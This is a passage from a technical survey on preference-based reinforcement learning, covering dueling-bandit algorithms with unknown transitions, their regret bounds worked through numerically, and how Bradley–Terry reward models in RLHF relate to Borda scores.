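The simulations are also limited because they used tuned constants. Tsuchiya and colleagues chose these constants in preliminary runs, with different random numbers, to make the regret as small as possible. They multiplied the theorem's learning rate by 64 for Algorithm 1 and by up to 4 for Algorithm 2, so the simulations don't show how the algorithms perform with the settings that the proofs cover.

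Both algorithms are designed to cope with an adversary that changes preferences between episodes, but the experiments kept preferences fixed throughout each run. A much simpler learner that explores for a while and then commits might have done as well under these conditions. No people judged the duels either. The computer instead drew every result from a preference matrix constructed for the lower bound.

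## What if the learner does not know the transitions?

Both algorithms have so far required the learner to know how likely each pair is to lead to each next state. A real recommender would have to learn these probabilities from its visitors. Algorithm 1 uses them to define the set of occupancy measures and to correct its loss estimates for how often it visits a state. Algorithm 2 uses them to compute its Q estimates and bonuses.

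Tsuchiya and colleagues adapt both algorithms to a learner that does not know the transitions at the start. Their 2025 version adapted only policy optimisation. The regret bounds still grow like $T^{2/3}$ in the long run, but they have two extra terms. For the recommender with five screens, 50 states and ten items, one of these terms is larger than the $T^{2/3}$ term for the first 700 billion sessions.

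In principle, transitions are easier to learn than preferences. They stay the same from episode to episode, and the learner sees the next state after every pair it shows. Each episode therefore provides $H$ useful observations, whether or not the learner is exploring.

### Counting transitions

For each state $s$ and pair $a$, the learner counts $N(s,a)$, the number of times it has shown $a$ in $s$, and $M(s,a,s')$, the number of those times that $s'$ came next. It estimates the transition probability as $\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=M(s,a,s')/N(s,a)$.

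The learner updates these estimates only at the start of an epoch. An epoch ends when the learner shows a pair in some state for the first time, or when the number of times it has shown a pair in some state has doubled since the epoch began. Jin and colleagues use this schedule to save computation. A pair that the learner has shown $n$ times in a state can have ended at most $1+\log_2 n$ epochs, so the larger recommender updates its estimates at most about 55,000 times in a million sessions. *The best of both worlds* (2021) gives a general bound of $4SA(\log T+1)$ epochs.

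At each update, the learner also calculates how far each estimate could plausibly be from the truth. Once $N(s,a)$ is at least 2, this margin is

$$\beta(s,a,s')=2\sqrt{\frac{\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,\iota}{N(s,a)-1}}+\frac{14\,\iota}{3\,(N(s,a)-1)},\qquad \iota=\log\frac{TSA}{\delta'}.$$

The number $\delta'$ controls the risk of error. With probability at least $1-4\delta'$, every true transition probability stays within its margin in every epoch. The confidence set consists of all transition kernels (complete tables of transition probabilities) whose entries lie within these margins.

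The margins are conservative. With the $\delta'$ that Tsuchiya and colleagues choose for Algorithm 1, $\iota$ is about 70 for the larger recommender and a million sessions. If the recommender has shown a pair 10,000 times in some state and half the visitors went on to a particular next state, the margin is 0.15, about 30 times the standard error. With fewer than about 1,600 observations, the interval around an estimate of 0.5 covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

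The margin is smaller for unlikely transitions. If none of the 10,000 visitors went to some other state, the learner can conclude that the probability of going there is at most 0.033. Earlier methods limited only the total error over all next states. Jin and colleagues limited the error for each next state separately, which removed a factor of $S$ from their regret bound.

### Choosing a policy and a kernel together

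With known transitions, the flow equations are linear in the occupancy measure $q$. If the kernel $P'$ is also unknown, they contain products $P'(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s,a)$ of two unknowns, so they are no longer linear. The solution is to treat each product as a single variable,

$$x(s,a,s')=q(s,a)\,P'(s'\mid s,a),$$

which is the probability that an episode visits $s$, shows $a$ there and moves to $s'$. Tsuchiya and colleagues call $x$ an extended occupancy measure. Summing it over $s'$ gives back $q(s,a)$. The flow equations become

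$$\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a',s)=\sum_{a,s'}x(s,a,s'),$$

and if $P^-$ and $P^+$ are the lowest and highest probabilities that the confidence set allows, the kernel is plausible when

$$P^-(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s,a)\ \le\ x(s,a,s')\ \le\ P^+(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s,a).$$

All these conditions are linear in $x$, and so is the requirement that every pair have a minimum probability. Suppose the learner in the three-item recommender example knows only that (2,2) leads to an engaged visitor with probability between 0.7 and 1. If it shows (2,2) on 40% of first screens, the corresponding $x$ can be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.40.

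*Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2019) combined confidence sets with occupancy measures for a learner that sees the losses of all actions after each episode. Jin and colleagues extended the method to a learner that sees only the losses of the actions it takes. Algorithm 1 now runs FTRL over the extended occupancy measures, and so chooses a policy and a plausible kernel together. The entropy penalty applies to $q$, as before. Since FTRL favours low estimated losses, it tends to choose kernels that make good states easy to reach.

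This makes the optimisation problem larger. If the 48 middle states of the larger recommender are spread evenly over its layers, the learner has to choose about 45,600 numbers before each session instead of about 5,000.

Algorithm 1 also never readmits a kernel that it has ruled out. At each update, it keeps only the kernels that satisfy both the old and the new limits. If no kernel does, it keeps the old set. This lets FTRL continue across epochs without restarting, because its usual regret bound still holds when the set of choices only shrinks.

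### Why the learner underestimates losses on purpose

FTRL now plans with a kernel that may be wrong. Let $\tilde q_t(s)$ be the planned probability of visiting $s$ and $q_t(s)$ the actual one, which the learner can't calculate. With known transitions, the loss estimate divides by $q_t(s)$. Algorithm 1 instead divides by the highest probability that any plausible kernel allows under its policy,

$$u_t(s)=\max_{P'}q^{P',\pi_t}(s).$$

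The learner computes $u_t(s)$ by working backwards from $s$. At each earlier state, it shifts as much probability as the margins allow towards the next states from which $s$ is easiest to reach.

If the true kernel is in the confidence set, $u_t(s)$ is at least $q_t(s)$, so the estimates are too low on average:

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat\ell_t(s,a)\big]=\ell_t(s,a)\cdot\frac{q_t(s)}{u_t(s)}.$$

In an earlier example, the recommender reached a state with probability 0.2, and an arm that lost a uniform comparison there received an estimated loss of 150. If the recommender knows only that the probability is at most 0.25, the estimate falls to 120. The estimate for a pair with a true loss of 0.533 then averages 0.427.

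Dividing by the planned probability $\tilde q_t(s)$ could make the estimates too high or too low. Jin and colleagues report that an earlier method of this kind had a regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$ with observed losses, which they reduced to $\sqrt T$ by dividing by the upper bound instead.

Overestimates are more dangerous because they can drive the learner away from a good state, where it would then collect little data to correct the mistake. Underestimates attract the learner to a state, and the resulting visits make its transition estimates more accurate. The proof makes this precise by splitting the regret in each episode into four parts. If $q^*_\rho$ is the occupancy measure of the best policy with exploration added, and angle brackets denote sums over states and pairs, then

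$$\langle q_t-q^*_\rho,\ell_t\rangle=\langle q_t-\tilde q_t,\ell_t\rangle+\langle\tilde q_t,\ell_t-\hat\ell_t\rangle+\langle\tilde q_t-q^*_\rho,\hat\ell_t\rangle+\langle q^*_\rho,\hat\ell_t-\ell_t\rangle.$$

- The last part is the error of the estimates where the best policy goes. The learner may have very little data about those states, but underestimates make this part zero or negative on average.
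- The second part is the error where the learner plans to go. Since $\tilde q_t(s)$ is at most $u_t(s)$, this part is at most $\sum_s(u_t(s)-q_t(s))$ on average, which depends only on how uncertain the visit probabilities are.
- The first part is the difference between planned and actual visits, which also shrinks as the confidence set does.
- The third part is the regret of FTRL. Its noise term is still $SK/\rho$ per episode, because the planned visit probability in the weight is no larger than the $u_t(s)$ in the denominator.

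### A larger bonus for Algorithm 2

Algorithm 2 uses the same counts and epochs. Because it still updates each state separately, it doesn't have to choose a kernel and can use each epoch's confidence set directly. To estimate Q, it divides by $u_t(s,a)+\delta$, where $u_t(s,a)=\pi_t(a\mid s)\,u_t(s)$ is an upper bound on the probability of visiting $s$ and showing $a$, and $\delta$ is a small constant. These estimates are therefore also too low on average.

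The bonus has to cover this additional underestimation. If $l_t(s,a)$ is the lowest visit probability that the confidence set allows, the bonus now starts from

$$m_t(s)=H\sum_a\bar\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\frac{2\delta+u_t(s,a)-l_t(s,a)}{u_t(s,a)+\delta}.$$

When the learner knows the transitions, $u_t$ and $l_t$ are equal and this formula is the same as the earlier one. Suppose $H=2$, $\delta=0.001$ and the base policy always shows the same pair in some state. If the learner knows that the policy shows this pair there in 6% of episodes, $m_t(s)$ is about 0.07. If the learner knows only that the figure is between 2% and 10%, $m_t(s)$ is about 1.6.

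The learner also doesn't know which later states a pair leads to, so it assumes the plausible kernel that makes the bonus largest:

$$M_t(s,a)=m_t(s)+\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)\max_{P'}\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar M_t(s'),$$

where $\bar M_t(s')$ is the average bonus at $s'$ when the learner draws its pair from $\pi_t$. Taking the maximum ensures that the bonus is at least as large as it would be under the true kernel, which the proof requires. The factor $1+1/H$ comes from Luo and colleagues. The proof for comparisons would also work without it, and including it changes the bound by at most a constant.

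### How large are the extra terms?

Up to logarithmic factors, Tsuchiya and colleagues prove the following bounds on expected regret.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from comparisons | $(H^3SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $(H^4SK^3)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Growing cost of unknown transitions | $HSK\sqrt T$ | $H^2SK\sqrt T$ |
| Fixed cost of unknown transitions | $HS^4K^2$ | $H^2S^4K^2$ |

Each bound is the sum of its three terms, or $HT$ if that is smaller. The terms due to unknown transitions are $H$ times as large for Algorithm 2 because an error in a visit probability affects Q-values, which can be as large as $H$.

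The growing regret term comes from sampling error. After $n$ observations of a pair in a state, the estimated next-state probabilities have a total error of about $\sqrt{S'/n}$, where $S'$ is the number of states in the next layer. Summing these errors over all visits gives about $S\sqrt{AT}$. Each error can affect up to $H$ later visits, so the total is $HS\sqrt{AT}=HSK\sqrt T$.

The fixed term comes from multiplying an error in the probability of reaching one state by an error in the probability of going from there to another. These products shrink like $1/n$, so their sum grows only logarithmically with $T$, but bounding them over many combinations of states and pairs introduces the factor $S^4K^2$. Tsuchiya and colleagues take this part of the proof from a lemma in *Best of Both Worlds Policy Optimization* by Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023). Dann and colleagues write the corresponding term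 in their own theorems about observed losses only as an unspecified polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $A$.

Terms like these are often called "lower-order" because the $T^{2/3}$ term exceeds them once $T$ is large enough. For the larger recommender, the three terms in the bound for Algorithm 1 give the following average regret per session, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | $T=10^6$ | $T=10^9$ | $T=10^{12}$ |
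|---|---|---|---|
| $(H^3SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
| $HSK\sqrt T$ | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.0025 |
| $HS^4K^2$ | 3,125 | 3.1 | 0.0031 |

The fixed term in the regret bound is about $3\times10^9$. Regret is at most 5 per session, so the bound is vacuous for roughly the first $6\times10^8$ sessions. The bound on average regret per session takes about $1.5\times10^9$ sessions to fall below 2.25, the most that a recommender showing random pairs can have. The $T^{2/3}$ term exceeds the fixed term only after about $7\times10^{11}$ sessions, or $S^{5.5}K^{2.5}$ in general.

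The bound for Algorithm 2 has a constant term of about $1.6\times10^{10}$ and guarantees nothing before about 3.4 billion sessions. Its $T^{2/3}$ term overtakes the constant term sooner, at about $3.5\times10^{11}$ sessions, but only because the $T^{2/3}$ term is larger.

The full bound is weaker still, because its fixed term includes a squared logarithmic factor, $\iota^2$. With this factor, the bound for Algorithm 1 guarantees nothing until about nine trillion sessions, even before counting the proof's unspecified constant.

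These figures are mainly due to the number of states. The small recommender has only two screens, three contexts and three items, so its constant term is only 1,458, ignoring logarithms, and the $T^{2/3}$ term exceeds it after 6,561 sessions.

These calculations are based on the theorems' guarantees, and the algorithms may learn much faster. After a billion sessions, the larger recommender has observed an average of about a million transitions for each combination of state and pair. With that many observations, the standard error of a transition probability is at most 0.0005, yet the fixed term still adds 3.1 per session to the bound. The learner has fewer observations for pairs it rarely shows, but the bound is probably still very loose. The simulations don't test how loose it is, because both algorithms knew the transitions in all of them.

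The lower bound for known transitions still applies because knowing less can't help the learner, so the $T^{2/3}$ term in the bound for Algorithm 1 is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave open whether the extra terms can be removed.

Not knowing the transitions adds an uncertain amount of regret, even when the learner observes losses. Jin and colleagues prove an upper bound of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$ and cite a lower bound of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, which differ by a factor of $\sqrt S$. If the added regret with comparisons were only $H\sqrt{SAT}$, it would exceed the $T^{2/3}$ term of Algorithm 1 only when $T$ is below $SK^4$. For the larger recommender, $SK^4$ is 500,000 sessions, so not knowing the transitions would make little difference after the first million sessions.

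## How does this relate to reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, robots and other systems on people's choices between two outputs. It usually assumes that a fixed hidden reward explains those choices, whereas the state-wise model allows any preferences. The two are still connected because, under idealised conditions, RLHF's reward model ranks options by their Borda scores.

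### From comparisons to a trained model

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined learning from comparisons with deep reinforcement learning. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the basic recipe in three stages.

1. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The responses may be curated examples, outputs from different checkpoints of a model, or new samples from a pre-trained model.
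2. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, which is the model that writes the responses, so that it earns higher rewards without moving too far from the original model.

The second stage normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward as the utility:

$$\Pr[y \text{ beats } y'\mid x]=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}}.$$

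A response whose reward is higher by 1 should win 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 should win 88% of the time. If $y^+$ is the response that a person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected, fitting the model means minimising the sum of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over all the comparisons. The third stage then maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

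where the Kullback–Leibler term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ controls how heavily to penalise this.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO still assumes that differences in reward explain people's choices, so it combines conflicting preferences in much the same way.

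| | RLHF for language models | State-wise model |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Two whole responses | Two arms at every state |
| Source of preferences | Usually a fixed hidden reward | Any probabilities, which may change between episodes |
| Objective | High learned reward, close to the original model | Low total Borda loss, measured by regret |
| Who chooses the pair | Developers, or sampling from a model | The learner, whose choice can also change the next state |
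| Data | Often collected before the policy is trained | One comparison at every step, while learning |

Tsuchiya and colleagues note that neither the state-wise model nor the comparison of whole trajectories reduces directly to the other.

### What would a state and an arm be?

The simplest way to apply this to a language model is to treat the prompt as the state and each possible response as an arm. Each episode then has one step, because the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. This is a dueling bandit with one state per prompt, so there is no extra regret from pairs that change the next state.

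The obstacle is the number of arms, $K$. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and each one is an arm. The regret bound of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is not useful when $K$ is this large.

Treating each token as an arm reduces $K$ to 50,000, but the state must then include the prompt and every token so far. There are again about $10^{470}$ states, and an episode has 100 steps. It is also unclear what people would compare. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, say that individual tokens are difficult to rate, which is a reason to compare whole texts. In RLHF, people judge the whole response, and the reward model has to spread that judgement over the tokens, as *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) describes.

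A chatbot that offers two replies at each turn seems a better match, but only if the user's choice doesn't affect the next state. The state is the conversation so far, and the arms could be the replies of ten candidate models. If the conversation continues from whichever reply the user picks, the transition probabilities change whenever preferences do, which the state-wise model rules out. The service could avoid this by always continuing from the first reply, for example, though users might find it strange when they had picked the second.

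### Comparing whole trajectories

In most of the theory behind RLHF, a judge compares two trajectories. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, proved some of the first results on how many comparisons learning requires. They point out that comparisons can reveal hidden rewards only up to a shift. Adding the same number to every reward changes the total of every trajectory of length $H$ equally, so no comparison can detect it.

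This shift doesn't change which policy is best, unlike the state-dependent shifts that go undetected in the state-wise model. But it still prevents the learner from estimating Q-values without bias, so Xu and colleagues can't use standard methods such as Q-learning.

Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and treats each state as a dueling bandit whose arms are single actions. To compare two actions, it takes each once from that state and follows the policy it has already found for the remaining steps, and a judge then picks the better continuation. In the three-item recommender, the judge would see that the visitor is bored after arm 1 and engaged after arm 2, and could take this into account.

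A hidden reward doesn't guarantee consistent preferences between policies. Suppose one policy earns a total reward of 1 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 0.01. The first has the higher average, but a judge who always picks the trajectory with the higher total picks the first policy's trajectory only 10% of the time. Such a judge can even have cyclic preferences between policies.

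| Policy | Possible totals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that a policy with a higher expected reward wins more than half its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in expected reward. With a further consistency condition, their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Here $A$ is the number of single actions, and total rewards are scaled to be at most 1. The lower bound is of order $SA/\varepsilon^2$.

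### Why these methods reach a faster rate

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, studied regret instead. They assume that each trajectory's score is a weighted sum of its $d$ known features, with unknown weights. The difference between two trajectories' scores determines the probability that one beats the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In each round, the learner runs two policies and sees which trajectory won. With known transitions, its regret over $T$ rounds is of order $d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the size of the scores. With unknown transitions, the regret still grows like $\sqrt T$.

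This is faster than the $T^{2/3}$ rate of the state-wise model because a hidden score makes comparisons between good options informative. The algorithm keeps a set of policies that might still be optimal and runs the two whose difference is most uncertain. As the set shrinks, both policies become nearly optimal, so running them adds little regret.

Searching over all these policies can be intractable even in small tabular problems. Wu and Sun gave the first algorithm with both sublinear regret and a practical running time in this setting. It fits a reward function to past comparisons, adds random noise to encourage exploration, and uses ordinary dynamic programming to find the best policy for the noisy rewards. It then generates one trajectory from this policy and one from the previous round's policy, and requests a judgement between them only if plausible reward functions differ enough on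 how the two compare.

The learner can ask fewer questions if it accepts more regret. If the regret grows like $T^{1-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ up to $1/2$, the number of questions grows like $T^{2\beta}$, and no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in $T$. With a million rounds and $\beta=1/4$, the learner asks for about a thousand judgements instead of a million, but its regret is about 32,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The number of questions matters when people are paid to answer them. Wu and Sun mention that the developers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained language model, used only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback.

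The $\sqrt T$ rate doesn't mean these algorithms need fewer episodes in practice. Wu and Sun's bound includes a term of order $d^{17/2}H^{11/2}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the rewards. In a tabular problem, $d$ is the number of state-action pairs. If the recommender with 50 states and five screens showed one of its ten items at a time, $d$ would be 500, and the bound would guarantee nothing until after more than $10^{25}$ rounds.

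The Bradley–Terry model introduces a constant, $\kappa=2+e^H+e^{-H}$, that grows exponentially with the episode length $H$ when each step has a reward of up to 1. It is about 150 for five steps and 485 million for twenty. The constant grows because a trajectory that is much better than another wins almost every comparison, which makes it hard to tell from the results how much better it is. Scaling total rewards to lie between 0 and 1 would reduce the constant to about 5, but this also assumes that judges are never very sure which trajectory is better.

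Tables are no use for problems with infinitely many states, where the learner has to generalise. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. Their learner also runs two policies per round and receives a single bit. Leaving out the dependence on $H$ and on a constant like $\kappa$, its regret is of order

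$$T^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}},$$

up to logarithms, where $b>1$ is larger for smoother problems. The exponent is about 0.92 for $b=2$ and 0.63 for $b=10$. So for rough problems, the guarantee grows faster than $T^{2/3}$ even though a hidden reward explains all the comparisons. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether their algorithm can reach the best possible rate.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

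Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) argue in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that learning from comparisons needs little new theory. When a hidden reward explains the preferences, they place an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface converts the judge's comparisons into the rewards the algorithm needs.

The interface keeps one reference trajectory $\tau_0$ and a set of reward functions consistent with the answers so far. When the algorithm queries the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, there are two possibilities.

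- If all the remaining reward functions nearly agree on the difference between $\tau$ and $\tau_0$, the interface returns that difference without asking anyone.
- If they disagree, it has the judge compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times and finds the reward difference that would produce the observed win rate. If $\tau$ wins 73% of the time under Bradley–Terry, the difference is about 1. The interface returns this number and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

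These rewards contain small errors, so the algorithm has to tolerate them. Wang and colleagues show that a tabular algorithm designed to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can tolerate errors of order $\varepsilon/H$ without needing more episodes. If the judge compares single state-action pairs, which may come from different states, their method needs about

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ episodes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ comparisons,}$$

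up to logarithms. Here $A$ again counts single actions, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into probabilities. The number of episodes is the same as for a learner that sees rewards.

The comparisons are harder to collect than this suggests. For the recommender with 50 states, ten items and five screens, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bounds are about six million episodes and 600 million comparisons, before dividing by $\alpha^2$. The interface also needs many independent answers to the same question. A person who has just compared two items will probably give the same answer again, so this would require many different judges who share the same hidden reward.

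The method also requires knowing exactly how rewards determine preference probabilities. Suppose an episode can end in one of three ways, and people prefer ending 1 to ending 2 with probability 0.7, ending 2 to ending 3 with probability 0.8, and ending 1 to ending 3 with probability 0.903. The learner can choose a gamble that leads to ending 1 with probability 0.61 and to ending 3 otherwise, or a safe option that always leads to ending 2.

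| Rule for turning rewards into probabilities | Rewards of endings 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.847, 0, −1.386 | −0.024 | Safe option |
| Straight line that flattens for large differences | 0.2, 0, −0.3 | 0.005 | Gamble |

Both rules fit the preferences, so no number of comparisons between the endings can show which option is better. (Wang and colleagues print the gamble's probabilities the other way round, which would make the safe option better under both rules.) Perfectly consistent judges cause the same problem. If ending 1 always beats ending 2, which always beats ending 3, the comparisons show the order of the endings but not how much better one is than another. Bradley–Terry can recover the size of these differences only because people sometimes choose the worse ending.

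### When no reward explains the preferences

For arbitrary preferences over trajectories, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. They turn the search into a game between two players, each of whom controls a separate copy of the MDP. The first player's payoff is the probability that its trajectory beats the second player's. If neither player can do better by changing policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

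The game becomes much simpler if preferences depend only on the final state, as when people judge a robot's cleaning by how the kitchen looks afterwards. Each player can then run an ordinary algorithm for MDPs with adversarial rewards. After each episode, the judge compares the two final states, and the winner gets a reward of 1 for its last step while the loser gets 0. Each player's rewards change from episode to episode because its opponent keeps learning.

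If both algorithms have sublinear regret, they produce an approximate von Neumann winner. The tabular algorithm of Jin and colleagues takes about $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to do this. The algorithms must handle an adversary that reacts, because each player's policy depends on earlier episodes. Guarantees like those of Tsuchiya and colleagues, which assume an oblivious adversary, would not be enough.

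A language model that writes one token at a time also fits this special case, since its final state contains the whole response. But the bound grows with the square of the number of states, and a language model has so many states that the bound is useless. Wang and colleagues give a more general algorithm for preferences over entire trajectories. They bound the number of episodes it needs but don't show that it is practical to run.

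"Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?" (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) concludes that RLHF may be no harder than standard reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for Borda losses, because the paper's results are about finding a good policy and don't count the losses from bad comparisons made during learning. The results also either assume that preferences come from hidden rewards or define the winner differently.

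### Reward models and Borda scores

People who compare responses often disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". This could be who the judge is, the day of the week, or whether the instructions were to pick the more helpful response or the less harmful one. Their result that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by Borda score holds under these conditions:

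- There are finitely many options.
- There is an unlimited number of comparisons, between pairs drawn uniformly at random.
- Every pair has a fixed probability of each result, and the order of presentation doesn't matter.
- The reward model can assign any number to any option.
- Fitting includes a small penalty on the squares of the rewards, which ensures a unique solution.

The result follows from setting the derivative of the fitting objective to zero. If $\hat u_i$ is the fitted reward of option $i$ and $B(i)$ its Borda score, then

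$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\sigma(\hat u_i-\hat u_j)+\lambda'\,\hat u_i=B(i),$$

where $\lambda'$ is proportional to the size of the penalty. The left-hand side is larger for options with higher fitted rewards, so the fitted rewards and the Borda scores have the same order. With a very small penalty, the model reproduces each option's average win rate, even if it gets individual win rates badly wrong.

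The cyclic matrix from the recommender's first screen shows how wrong they can be.

| | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 beats arm 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Arm 2 beats arm 3 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Arm 1 beats arm 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The fitted model ranks arm 1 first and predicts that it beats arm 3 two times in three, although arm 1 actually loses 60% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) observes that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF would always choose the option with the highest Borda score.

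Hidden context can also include the date of a comparison, which connects this result to preferences that change over time. In a one-state problem with an oblivious adversary, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to uniformly drawn comparisons from all rounds would give the top rank to the arm that is best in hindsight.

### What the Borda ranking ignores

Borda scores depend on how often an option wins comparisons, not on how strongly people prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that could mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and would find this slightly annoying, which gives it a value of −1 for each of them, while its value for each of the others is 10. Mentioning the grants would have an average value of 1.2 per user but would lose 80% of comparisons against leaving them out. No method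 that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. The Borda ranking does match it in some cases, such as when hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every option's value.

They also tested reward models on a dataset in which some judges had compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, they counted how often each model gave a harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one.

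| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both combined, predicting a range of rewards and penalising uncertainty | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model estimates how much an option's reward varies with the hidden context and penalizes options whose reward varies a lot. This nearly halved the failures, with a small loss of accuracy. The experiment shows that combining the two criteria causes problems, but it does not test the Borda result, because many other ways of combining them would also give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%.

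Actual reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, they learn from few comparisons and have to generalise across prompts and responses. Assuming uniform pairs is also unrealistic, because developers often sample responses from a model. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score with opponents drawn from the distribution that produced the responses, which can change the winner. If a model produces arms 1, 2 and 3 of the cyclic matrix with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, their scores become 0.51, 0.35 and 0.53, and arm 3 overtakes arm 1. Training on this result would change the mix of responses, and therefore the scores in the next round of data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites such shifts as a reason RLHF differs from an election with a fixed list of candidates.

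Developers can also change the rule itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitably weighting the comparisons makes the fitted ranking follow majority preferences whenever those preferences are consistent.

### What the tabular results imply

Informative comparisons can include bad options, and how much this matters depends on who sees them. Reading a poor response does not harm paid annotators, so developers can have them compare random pairs and release only the final model. The slower $T^{2/3}$ rate arises only when the comparisons count towards the regret.

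If a company tests models on its users by showing each user replies from two of ten candidates, and wants to minimise Borda regret, it cannot avoid the $T^{2/3}$ rate for dueling bandits, even if the responses have known features. It could do better if it had good reason to believe that a hidden reward explains its users' choices, at least when it knows how rewards determine win probabilities and the rewards don't change.

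The Borda link also doesn't extend to problems with several steps. Fitted rewards and Borda scores have the same order at each state, but a policy's value sums them over states, so it also depends on their sizes. Suppose there are two arms and two screens. On the first screen, arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 0.7, but showing arm 1 twice leads to a visitor who is indifferent between the arms, while showing arm 2 twice leads to a visitor who prefers one arm with probability 0.88. The table assumes the best choice on the second screen and sets the average fitted reward at each state to zero.

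| First screen | Sum of Borda scores | Sum of Bradley–Terry rewards |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 | 0.42 + 0 = 0.42 |
| (2,2) | 0.40 + 0.69 = 1.09 | −0.42 + 1.00 = 0.57 |

The Borda criterion favours (1,1), while the fitted rewards favour (2,2), because Bradley–Terry gives more weight to strong preferences. An algorithm with low Borda regret could therefore learn a different policy from the one RLHF would produce from the same comparisons.

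## What other models allow preferences that no reward explains, or that someone corrupts?

In the state-wise model, the adversary's chosen preferences also determine the learner's losses, so if visitors turn against arm 1, showing it really has become worse. Other researchers use "adversarial" for answers that misrepresent what people want, or for a training method that uses only uncorrupted data.

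| What is adversarial | What the adversary can do | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Changing preferences | Set every preference probability in every episode | Best fixed policy under those preferences |
| Corrupted answers | Falsify a limited number of answers | Best choices under the true preferences |
| Strategic judges | Answer as if they wanted something else, to steer the result | Policy with the highest average utility for the judges |
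| The algorithm itself | Nothing, because it exists only inside the training method | Best policy under the true reward |

For changing preferences, the representative guarantee is that of Algorithm 1, whose regret against an oblivious adversary is of order $(H^3SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, put the adversary inside the algorithm. Their learner has a fixed set of trajectory comparisons, and a hidden reward explains the answers. It trains a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $r$ against each other. The policy maximises its advantage over the policy $\mu$ that produced the data, while the reward model minimises

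$$V_r^{\pi}-V_r^{\mu}+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r,\hat r).$$

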